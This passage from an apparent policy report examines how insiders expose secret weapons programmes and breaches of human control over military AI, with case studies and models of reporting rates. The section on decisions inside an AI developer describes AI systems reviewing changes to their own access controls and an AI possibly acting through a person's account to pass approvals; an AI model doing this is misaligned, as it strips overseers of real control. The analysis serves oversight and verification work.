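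Western governments suspected a Soviet programme but badly underestimated it. Their strongest clue was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 that killed at least 68 people. The spores had escaped from a military laboratory that was part of the wider weapons programme, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the leak in 1992.

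Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in autumn 1989 during a business trip to France. He described a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, the agency's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. He later published as Ken Alibek.

The Soviet Union had therefore concealed a treaty breach for more than fourteen years with a workforce the size of a small city's. This is hard to reconcile with Melman's expectation that a large programme would be exposed because one defector is enough. If 30,000 people had known about the breach, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it each year, about 30 reports a year would have reached the outside world, but the public record contains one defector of Pasechnik's rank before 1990.

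Compartmentalisation probably accounts for much of the difference. A technician who grew bacteria in a fermenter could believe that the product was a vaccine, or that the work was defensive. Suppose that only 300 people, an invented figure, understood the whole purpose. Over fourteen years they would have had about 4,200 person-years in which to speak, so one report would imply a rate of roughly one per 4,000 person-years. Western services may also have had earlier informants whose names remain secret. It is unclear from the record whether very few people knew the purpose or those who knew were unusually silent. Either way, outsiders could infer very little from the number of employees about their chance of hearing of the breach.

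Senior staff did understand the work, but they had other reasons to keep quiet. Alibek says he believed the United States had its own hidden programme until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. Someone who thinks both sides are cheating may see no wrong to report. The secret police also watched the institutes and controlled foreign travel. Pasechnik left when those controls were loosening, and Alibek left after the Soviet Union had collapsed. So did Sergei Popov, who had worked in the programme since 1976 and had headed divisions at two of its institutes. These three senior scientists left within about three years of each other, while nobody of comparable rank is known to have left in the previous decade and a half. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the chance to leave mattered at least as much as conscience.

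Melman had warned that a government which routinely terrorised its population could compel silence about secret production even if people resented it. His remedy relied on broadcasts, postal reporting and protection by an international inspectorate, and Soviet biologists had none of these.

Pasechnik's disclosures led to action, but slowly. The British and American governments kept them secret and confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government in private in 1990. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied everything and obstructed the inspection. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia agreed to further visits that September, but it never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. The US State Department has alleged in recent years that Russia still has an offensive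 programme, which Russia denies. Both defectors built new careers abroad.

### Secret programmes that broke no treaty in force

Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s it began building a reactor near the town of Dimona, with an underground plant for separating plutonium. American experts visited the reactor several times in the 1960s but didn't find the plant. The Israelis had reportedly bricked up the lifts down to it.

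Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site for about nine years. Before losing his job in 1985, he smuggled in a camera and took nearly 60 photographs, some of them inside the underground plant. He told the Sunday Times in London that about 150 of the site's 2,700 employees had access to that plant. The newspaper had nuclear physicists question him and examine the pictures before it published the story on 5 October 1986. The physicists estimated from the plant's output that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

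American intelligence had believed since at least the early 1970s that Israel possessed nuclear weapons. Vanunu revealed more about the programme, including its scale, and provided evidence that the public could see. Israel kept the programme and its policy of neither confirming nor denying its arsenal. Days before publication, Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel by ship. A court sentenced him to eighteen years for treason and espionage, and he spent more than eleven of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country.

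Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed a new family of Soviet nerve agents, now known as Novichok. His job was to make sure that foreign spies couldn't detect the work from traces in air or water, so he knew what the institute was making and how much of it was escaping. He first wrote about the programme in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, but the article attracted little attention. In September 1992, he and the chemist Lev Fedorov published a second article in *Moscow News*, and American newspapers reported the story.

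At that time international law prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their development or possession. States had only just negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. But Mirzayanov's disclosure that Soviet scientists had gone on developing chemical weapons called into question a public promise by Gorbachev, who had announced in 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped producing them. Whether this work broke the promise depends on whether experimental batches count as production. Human-control commitments leave a similar gap when they cover systems in service but not systems under test.

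The Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 for revealing state secrets. They tried him behind closed doors in early 1994, after weeks in custody, but dropped the charges that March under pressure from scientists and governments abroad. He later emigrated to the United States. The convention's members did not add the agents he had described to its lists of declared chemicals until 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The convention's general ban on toxic chemicals as weapons had already covered these agents, but inspectors had no routine duty to look for them.

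Neither Vanunu nor Mirzayanov had a treaty body to approach, so both went to newspapers. Vanunu's photographs let independent experts judge his claims within weeks. Mirzayanov relied mostly on his own testimony and his position at the institute, and foreign governments could treat the matter as an internal Russian affair.

### Who found out first in Iraq and Iran?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up under inspection. Tanner notes that measures victors impose on a defeated state are coercive and often punitive. In that respect, Iraq's scientists had more in common with Weimar Germans than with citizens whose government had freely signed a treaty.

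Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had directed Iraq's weapons programmes. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a family feud and talked to UN inspectors there two weeks later. Before they met him, Iraq invited the inspectors to Baghdad, led them to a chicken farm and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, which it claimed Kamel had hidden. It also admitted for the first time that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel that was under international safeguards.

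According to the inspectors, their own work had led Iraq to admit part of its biological weapons programme before Kamel fled, though politicians later gave him most of the credit. Vice President Dick Cheney, for example, argued in August 2002 that the world had often learned more from defections than from inspections in Iraq. The inspectors had traced imports of nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients on which bacteria grow, many times what Iraqi hospitals could have used. Iraq couldn't explain the quantity, and on 1 July 1995, five weeks before Kamel fled, it admitted to having produced biological agents for weapons. It still denied having filled any weapons with them.

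The dates suggest that the inspectors exposed the programme's existence and that Kamel's defection revealed its extent. The defection had this effect largely because the Iraqi government feared what he would say, since it released the documents before the inspectors had interviewed him. A defection can therefore help a verifier even if the defector tells it little. The inspectors' earlier work also mattered, because they knew which gaps in Iraq's story to ask about.

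Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. American and British officials who cited him before the 2003 invasion seldom mentioned this. They gave more weight to informants such as "Curveball", who had made up his story. No stockpiles turned up after the invasion. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen from his own clan killed him within days.

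The origin of the information about Iran's programme is still disputed. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002 that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a nuclear fuel plant. That December, analysts in Washington used satellite images to identify Natanz as a uranium enrichment site, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors saw centrifuges there in February 2003.

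The group said that its information came from sources inside Iran. If so, anonymous insiders exposed the site, and the exiles passed on their reports. According to press accounts, American intelligence was already watching Natanz. Some journalists have reported that Israel gave the information to the group to conceal Israel's own sources. No published evidence settles the question. Even if the information came from Israel, Israeli intelligence might have learned of the site from an insider.

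Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but building Natanz in secret did not by itself break the rules then in force, because Iran's agreement with the agency required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. In 2003, however, the agency found that Iran had broken the rules by importing and processing uranium without reporting it, and had tested centrifuges with some of it at another site. The disclosure of Natanz gave inspectors a reason to ask the questions that uncovered this. Iran suspended enrichment later that year, resumed it in 2006, and went on to install thousands of centrifuges at Natanz.

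### The six cases side by side

| Case | Treaty position | Who knew | How long secrecy held | Who told whom | What outsiders already knew | The programme afterwards | The person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Breach of the Treaty of Versailles | Probably thousands | Leaked repeatedly during the 1920s | Kreiser and Ossietzky told the public, 1929 | Allied governments knew most of it | Continued, openly from 1935 | Kreiser fled; Ossietzky went to prison, then a concentration camp |
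| Biopreparat | Breach of the Biological Weapons Convention | 30,000–40,000 employees, of whom an unknown share understood the purpose | Over 14 years | Pasechnik told Britain, 1989; Alibek told the United States, 1992 | Suspected a much smaller programme | Russia admitted it in 1992; military laboratories stayed closed | Both settled abroad |
| Israel's arsenal | No treaty broken | About 150 with access to the underground plant | About 20 years for the details | Vanunu told the Sunday Times, 1986 | American intelligence believed the weapons existed | Continued | Abduction and 18 years in prison |
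| Soviet nerve agents | No treaty in force | Unknown | About 20 years | Mirzayanov told Russian newspapers, 1991–92 | Unclear | Russia signed a ban in 1993; the agents joined its lists in 2019 | Arrest, trial, dropped charges, emigration |
| Iraq | Breach of Security Council terms and nuclear safeguards | Probably thousands, but few in the biological work | About 10 years for the biological work | Kamel told UN inspectors, 1995 | Inspectors had forced a partial admission | Iraq released documents and admitted more | Killed after returning, 1996 |
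| Natanz | Secret construction was lawful; undeclared nuclear material was a breach | Unknown | About 2 years for the site, 17 for the centrifuge work | Exile group told the press, 2002 | American intelligence reportedly knew | Inspection and suspension, then expansion | Sources unknown |

Disclosure had the most effect where somebody could demand access. UN inspectors were already working in Iraq when Kamel fled, and the atomic agency had a right to inspect in Iran. Britain and the United States could press Gorbachev because he wanted better relations with them. Kreiser and Vanunu reached large audiences, but no outside body was both able and willing to make Germany or Israel stop. Six cases are too few to prove that the choice of recipient made the difference. Iraq had lost a war and the Soviet Union was close to collapse, so both might have given way to other pressure.

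Most of the people who escaped serious punishment got out of their government's reach and stayed there, as Pasechnik, Alibek and Kreiser did. Ossietzky remained in Germany, Kamel went back to Iraq, and Israeli agents seized Vanunu abroad. Mirzayanov stayed and was let go, but a Soviet court ten years earlier would hardly have released him.

In most of these programmes, outsiders could also check the insider's story against physical evidence. Vanunu had photographs of bomb components, the inspectors in Iraq had import records for growth medium, and satellites could photograph the halls at Natanz. An engineer who reports a forbidden change to a drone's software may have nothing comparable unless he copies the code or the test logs, which can be a crime.

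### Programmes that no insider made public

The table includes only secrets that came out, so it leaves out any programme that is still hidden. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Several hundred people had worked on the project. Foreign governments had suspected it since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, but the public had no confirmation until President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the project in 1993. If he had said nothing, the bombs might still be only a rumour.

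The volume containing Melman's argument about the lone defector also includes an older example, the network of secret workshops that the Haganah, the underground Jewish army, ran under British rule in Palestine. Some had more than a hundred workers. The British could search houses under curfew and inspect roads, ports and airports, but Melman reports that they found no more than one per cent of the illegal arms, and that the underground's leaders knew of no proven British agent in their ranks. His information came from former members, who had reason to be proud of their record. The workers also shared a cause and regarded the inspectors as an occupying power, which probably made them much more likely to stay loyal than conscripts or contractors would be.

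Inspectors and intelligence services uncovered other programmes without a known whistleblower. In 1992 the atomic agency's analysis of samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 2009 Western governments revealed Iran's second enrichment plant, at Fordow, after their intelligence services had watched it for years. Israel bombed an undeclared reactor in Syria in September 2007.

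Some of these apparent intelligence successes may have depended on insiders. The CIA later released photographs from inside the Syrian reactor building without saying how it had got them. In Taiwan, Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute, secretly informed the CIA about a weapons programme for years. He left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington then made Taiwan shut the programme down. Governments protect such people by keeping their role secret, so published cases understate how much insiders contribute to the discovery of secret programmes. These cases also overstate how often insiders expose programmes, because the ones that insiders kept quiet about are missing. Historians can't yet say which error is larger, and a reporting rate based only on the well-known cases would contain both.

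## Which breaches of human control can an insider see?

People who exposed secret weapons programmes had usually seen things that were plainly weapons. A breach of human control is harder to recognise for someone who writes drone software or sells cloud storage to an army, because the same code or contract can be lawful or a breach depending on whether a human makes the decision. Each of four kinds of breach has different witnesses, who could show a verifier different records.

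| Breach | Who would know | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Someone switches on an autonomous mode in a weapon | Programmers, testers, operators, maintenance crews, military lawyers, commanders | Source code, settings, test reports, the order to use the mode |
| Human approval becomes a formality | The people who approve, their supervisors, analysts who check the machine's accuracy | Times of approvals, instructions to staff, accuracy checks |
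| A company supplies AI for a use its policy forbids | Sales, support and finance staff, engineers, company lawyers, the customer's staff | Contracts, invoices, support requests, emails |
| A developer lets AI take internal decisions it said people would take | Engineers who run internal tools, security staff, safety testers, managers | Permission settings, approval logs, release records |

### An autonomous mode in a weapon

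In the earlier drone example, an update removed the approval step, but a commander could get the same result without changing the software. Suppose programmers gave the drone an autonomous mode for a lawful purpose, such as shooting down missiles aimed at a base, and the commander orders crews to use it against people. The programmers and testers would see nothing new. The crews would know, but their evidence might be only a setting in the drone's log and a spoken order.

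The people who understand the code often work separately from those who understand the rule. A tester who finds that the autonomous mode works has confirmed that it meets the contract, while a military lawyer who would recognise the breach from the order may never see that order.

Operators can miss a breach even while flying the drone. If the console still shows a confirmation prompt but the drone can now fire without confirmation, the operator will keep pressing a button that does nothing. The crew could expose the change by withholding approval and watching whether the drone fires anyway, but they have little reason to try this in combat. A maintenance engineer who notices that the installed software version differs from the approved one has better evidence than the operator.

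### Approval in twenty seconds

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had first-hand involvement with AI that generated targets. The officers described nominal approval, in which a human formally confirms a machine's decision without really examining it, rather than a secret mode.

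According to these officers, the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members, such as their patterns of communication, and searched for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. Anyone whose score passed a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, though the number changed whenever the army moved the threshold.

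The officers said that human checks shrank in stages. Intelligence staff first examined a random sample of several hundred targets by hand and found that Lavender had correctly linked about 90 per cent of them to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence. For junior targets, they only had to check that the person was male, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. An officer the magazine calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate review of expected civilian deaths still had to follow.

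At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of those people were not members, and checking each target's sex would not have caught the men among them.

The Israeli army rejected this account. In its response to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. It also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, contrasts the two accounts.

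Documents help with only part of the dispute. +972 Magazine obtained slides and footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine that ranked Palestinians by their resemblance to known Hamas members, and said the army had used it to identify missile commanders in 2021. His account is hard to reconcile with the army's denial that it used AI for prediction. But he also said that people made the final decisions, and the slides cannot show how long anyone spent on a target in October 2023.

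*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the army's systems. A computer log of when each target appeared and when an officer approved it might settle the matter, though the army could still answer that another analyst had studied the file earlier. A list of approvals alone would support the army, because it would show a human name beside every strike.

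The officers' accounts also differ. One said that the army could kill up to 20 civilians for each junior target, and another said 15. One said that mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the sweeping approval came only after about two weeks. Honest people often disagree about such details months later, but an outsider without documents cannot tell who is right. The sources said the army had stopped targeting junior militants in civilian homes on a mass scale by the time the investigation appeared in April 2024, so their testimony came too late to prevent the practice.

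Some of these witnesses did not think the lack of human judgement was wrong. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another officer argued that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant. B. spoke to the magazine partly because he thought killing so many Palestinians would make Israelis less safe in the long run. A verifier who asked him to report breaches of human control might have heard nothing, but one who asked what he did with each target would have learned about the 20 seconds he spent on it.

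### Selling AI for a forbidden use

Staff at a supplier are more likely to have written evidence, because a sale produces contracts and invoices. But these records can show what a customer bought without showing how the customer used it.

Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, became public through the company's own staff. Information about the work circulated on an internal mailing list, and the following week, in March 2018, Conger and Cameron reported it from anonymous sources in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. More than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter and more than a dozen resigned, according to VentureBeat (2018).

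A member of Google's sales team had warned that the company's role in Maven "will eventually get out", according to emails that The Intercept (2018) obtained. She also explained that the contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, and that its terms prevented press releases without mutual consent. VentureBeat reported that, according to the emails, Maven was worth $15 million over the next 18 months and as much as $250 million in later years.

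Google adopted its AI principles only after the Maven protest, so the project did not break a published Google rule on AI weapons. By exposing work they thought was wrong, the staff helped create a commitment that later insiders could hold the company to. Google also decided not to renew the contract, although The Intercept (2019) later obtained a company email that appeared to hedge on cutting all ties with the project. Nolan (2026) compares the episode with protests over a newer Pentagon contract and finds that employees' influence has since waned.

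The leaked emails left the military use unclear. A year after the first reports, The Intercept (2019) wrote that the Pentagon had refused to release records and that the public knew little beyond the outline. It was still asking whether Google's work had no lethal purpose, as the company claimed.

The dispute over Microsoft and Unit 8200 went further because insiders at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence talked to journalists. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians and require customers to apply human oversight to AI. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, revealed that the unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The journalists had 11 inside sources and internal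 Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes.

Three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had announced that its own review had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, but it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

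*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from IHRB, an institute that studies business and human rights, argues that this review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least. Employees in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, appeared to understand the project's military purpose. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

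Microsoft's first review missed the problem even though the company had full authority to question its own staff. This is a reason not to rely on interviews alone, despite Scher and Thiergart's confidence in them. The review may have failed because of divided loyalty, or because security clearances can require employees to keep a customer's secrets from their own headquarters. Microsoft has since begun to review how it manages clearances in some countries, but it has not said that they caused the failure.

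The published allegations gave Microsoft a more precise question to investigate, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to do so. On 25 September 2025, Smith, the company's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some services to a unit of the defence ministry. He said the investigators had used financial statements, emails and other business records, without opening the customer's files. These records contained evidence of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. The army's earlier denial that Microsoft was working with it on storing data does not fit these records well.

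Smith also said the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft who knew things the company could not access under its privacy commitments. Those sources could say what the recordings were for, but not how much storage the ministry used or where it was, which Microsoft's records showed.

Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the findings unchanged and described a new channel for staff to report misuse of technology anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that the investigators did not examine the stored data, so they did not establish what the recordings contained or how the army used them. The summary left out the departure of the head of Microsoft Israel. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that he left after an inquiry into whether local managers had been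 fully open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a confidential complaint about Google that a former employee filed in August 2025 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of financial markets. Google accepted that it had given help but disputed that the help was important. The newspaper reviewed the complaint and its attached internal documents. The regulator does not publish complaints and declined to comment, so the public account depends on the Post.

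In July 2024, according to those documents, someone with an Israeli army email address asked Google's cloud division for help getting Gemini, Google's AI model, to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The person's name matched the name of an employee at CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint calls an army contractor. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests before the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself.

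Google's principles at the time ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google told the Post that it had given ordinary help-desk advice, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any "meaningful" use. The Post quotes Google's price for tracking objects in video as 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 free minutes. At that price, 200 dollars would cover about 39 hours of footage a month, though Gemini's charges may have differed. That is very little footage for an army, but the principles, as the Post describes them, had no exemption for small customers.

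The documents show that Google answered the request, but not that the footage came from Gaza or that anyone used the results in an attack. The complaint claims a link to the operations there but cites no specific evidence for it. A support worker could reasonably have seen a technical fault and missed the significance of the email address. Google had dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, before the complaint, so the former employee accused it of misleading investors while the pledges were still in force.

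### Decisions inside an AI developer

The fourth kind of breach happens inside a company that builds AI. Suppose a developer has promised that a person will review every change an AI system makes to the code that controls its own access to computers. Engineers then let a second AI system review the changes, and a manager's account approves whatever the second system passes. The people who run the review tool would know, and so might security staff who see approvals arriving at all hours.

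A company that requires people to approve changes is likely to have plenty of records, because its software logs who approved each change and when. But the name in the log may mislead, because an AI system might be using that person's account, or the person might be approving changes too fast to read them. Someone who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day without a break spends at most 72 seconds on each, on average. An insider who copied a day's log could show that rate to a regulator, but would still have to explain how complicated the changes were and what else the reviewer had seen.

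Staff may fail to recognise a gradual breach because nobody decides to commit it. One team might automate the first review of each change, another might let the system approve small changes, and a third might widen the definition of "small". Each step looks like an ordinary improvement to an engineer who has not read the company's public promise. Safety staff who know the promise may not know how the system now works. Outside evaluators are even less likely to notice if the company lets them test the model but not observe its daily work.

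### Where testimony has to stand alone

A breach leaves documents when it requires someone to change software, grant permission or supply a service. If the official procedure stays the same but people stop paying attention, the only evidence may be testimony. An autonomous mode and an AI developer's internal tools should both produce technical records, though a spoken order to use an existing mode may leave none. A supplier's staff can get business records more easily than a soldier can get secret military ones. Nominal approval is the hardest breach to document because the forms are complete.

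Microsoft disabled services 50 days after the August report, while the dispute over Lavender remains unresolved. Documents probably explain only some of that difference. Microsoft could examine its own records and cut off a customer without giving up its main business. The Israeli army was answering accusations about its own conduct in a war, and no outside body could make it open its logs.

### What "appropriate" does to an honest witness

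The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate" human judgement, and Google's April 2026 agreement for classified Pentagon work has similar wording. According to The Next Web, the agreement does not define "appropriate human oversight and control", and its list of uses to avoid is advisory rather than binding. Nobody outside the Pentagon can monitor the classified networks, so Google's staff would be unlikely to see a breach even if they could agree on what counted as one.

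An American officer who worked as B. described could truthfully report that he approved each target in 20 seconds, after checking only that it was a man. His commander could accept the whole report and reply that 20 seconds was appropriate for a junior target chosen by a system with 90 per cent accuracy. They would then be disagreeing about what "appropriate" means, and the officer's knowledge of what happened could not settle that.

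If the rule instead required the officer to read the intelligence on each target and write down a reason for approving it, he would know on his first day that he was breaking it. His commander would have to deny the facts, and other officers or computer logs could contradict that denial. The replies in two of the real cases fit this pattern. The Israeli army described a fairly definite duty to examine each target and disputed the officers' account of what they did. Google accepted that it had answered the support request but disputed whether the use was meaningful.

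Vague wording also makes a gradual breach harder to notice. If the time spent on each target falls from ten minutes to five, then to one, then to 20 seconds, there is no particular day when it stops being appropriate. An officer who joins at the end may assume 20 seconds is normal.

Armed forces have a practical reason for flexible language. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days. A single minimum review time would not suit both, and an officer could meet it by leaving a file open for the required time. A rule could instead specify what a person must do before each type of decision, such as reading the original intelligence or recording a reason. Staff could still reduce the requirement to a formality by pasting the same reason into every file, but an insider could then use the files as evidence.

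## How likely is it that someone speaks, and what changes when AI does more of the work?

An insider may see a breach, have the documents to prove it, and still say nothing. The chance that at least one insider speaks depends on how many people know, how willing each is to report, and how long the breach lasts.

Let N be the number of insiders who know of a breach, and let p be the reporting rate, the probability that one such insider reports it within a year. One insider stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, and for T years with probability (1 − p)^T. If the insiders decide independently, all N of them stay silent for T years with probability (1 − p)^(NT). The chance of at least one report is therefore

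1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

Suppose p is 0.001, so each insider has one chance in a thousand of reporting in any given year. The chance of at least one report within three years is about 99.8 per cent with 2,000 insiders and about 11 per cent with 40. The average wait for the first report is roughly 1/(Np), or six months for the large group and 25 years for the small one. For the small group to be as likely as the large one to produce a report, each member would need about a 5 per cent chance of reporting each year, roughly fifty times as high.

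N counts only the people who recognise the breach, and a weapons programme with 10,000 employees may have 40 of them. The length of the breach, T, matters just as much, because N and T enter the formula only as a product. Forty people are as likely to expose a breach over fifty years as 2,000 people are in one year.

### Estimating the reporting rate from exposed secrets

The value of 0.001 is only an assumption. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from real secrets. He wanted to know whether large alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed hidden, so his p covers any inside leak that exposes the secret, even an accidental one.

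Grimes used three American cases. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a programme of internet surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the smallest p that fitted this assumption. The last two columns of the table show the results of putting his values into the simple formula above.

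| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest p | Chance of exposure in three years, 2,000 insiders | The same, 40 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 77% | 2.9% |

Grimes deliberately kept these values low. For PRISM, he counted the entire NSA staff, although far fewer people would have known about the programme, and spreading one leak over more people lowers the estimated chance that any one of them would leak. Even so, 0.001 is about four times his highest value and nearly 250 times his lowest.

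His own equation gives somewhat different results for large groups. He treats the chance that at least one person leaks in a year as the yearly rate of exposure, which therefore cannot exceed 1. For p = 0.001 and three years, his equation gives 92.5 per cent with 2,000 insiders and still about 11 per cent with 40. Even with unlimited insiders, it would give a secret a 5 per cent chance of lasting three years. Because of this limit, he calculated similar times to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure for a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants (3.7 years) and a suppressed cancer cure with 714,000 (3.2 years).

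Five weeks later, Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) to his equations for groups that shrink as their members die. The original curves showed the chance of exposure eventually falling, which can't be right because an exposed secret stays exposed. His conclusions for groups of constant size did not change.

A more serious problem is that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Secrets that were never discovered would lower the estimate, but they can't appear in anyone's data. He conceded that this might make p too high, but argued that his other assumptions were so cautious that the true value was more likely to be higher than his estimate.

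That caution can change p a lot. Only 28 FBI analysts worked on the discredited hair comparisons, and if Grimes had counted them alone, p would have been about 0.0044, 18 times his figure. But nobody can measure how much the missing cases would lower p. The Soviet biological programme, which lasted more than fourteen years with at least 30,000 employees, fits his lowest value far better than 0.001.

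Three cases are also very little data. Even with exact head counts, a single wait of six years would fit yearly exposure rates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The FBI case shows that an insider can report a problem long before it is exposed. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Grimes counts this as six years of secrecy. A verifier counting reports would instead conclude that an insider spoke almost at once and his superiors did nothing.

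The formula also holds only if insiders decide independently. Suppose a violator has an even chance of assembling a group in which nobody would ever report, and that in any other group each member has a reporting rate of 0.002. The average rate is still 0.001, but the chance that 2,000 insiders produce a report within three years drops from 99.8 to 50 per cent. For 40 insiders, the chance hardly changes. A large number of insiders is therefore much less reassuring if the same ideology or secret police could keep them all silent.

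### When everyone waits for someone else

Insiders may also consider what other insiders will do when deciding whether to speak. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which a group needs only one volunteer, but volunteering requires a sacrifice. He linked the game to diffusion of responsibility, in which people who witness an emergency together tend to leave it to someone else to call for help.

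Suppose that each of N insiders gains b if the breach comes to light, whoever reports it, and that anyone who reports pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. An insider who reports ends up with b − c. One who stays silent gets b if at least one of the others reports, and nothing if none do. If each of the others stays silent with probability s, silence is worth b × (1 − s^(N−1)) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone follows the same strategy and nobody could do better by changing it, so reporting and silence must be worth the same. This gives s^(N−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody speaks is s^N, or

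(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If the cost of reporting is a fifth of the benefit, two insiders each report with probability 0.8, and both stay silent 4 per cent of the time. With a hundred insiders, each reports with a probability of about 0.016, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to nearly 20 per cent. That chance can't rise above c/b, which is 20 per cent here, so adding more witnesses makes almost no difference.

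Whether someone speaks depends much more on what each insider would lose by reporting (c) than on the number of witnesses. If c is 90 per cent of what exposure is worth to the insider personally (b), the chance of silence is 81 per cent with two people and about 90 per cent with a hundred. If c is larger than b, nobody reports. For many people b will be small compared with a career, however much exposure is worth to the world. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that speaking up had damaged the whistleblower's career prospects in 43 to 57 per cent of its cases.

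Experiments have not confirmed the prediction that larger groups are more likely to end up without a volunteer. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the game, also notes that large groups that have overcome this kind of free-riding are not hard to find. The game is more useful for warning that extra witnesses may add little than for predicting that they will make a report less likely.

The simple formula suits insiders who act for private reasons, such as conscience, anger at a superior or a chance to emigrate, and who don't know or care whether a colleague will speak first. Compartmentalisation makes the formula fit better because insiders can't tell who else knows. Diekmann's game suits a team whose members all know of the breach, want it stopped and believe that one report will be enough, such as a drone crew that has discussed the missing approval step. But the game describes a single decision,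 not a yearly rate, so it can't predict how long a secret will last. It also fits badly if officials tend to dismiss a lone witness, because a second report would then be worth making.

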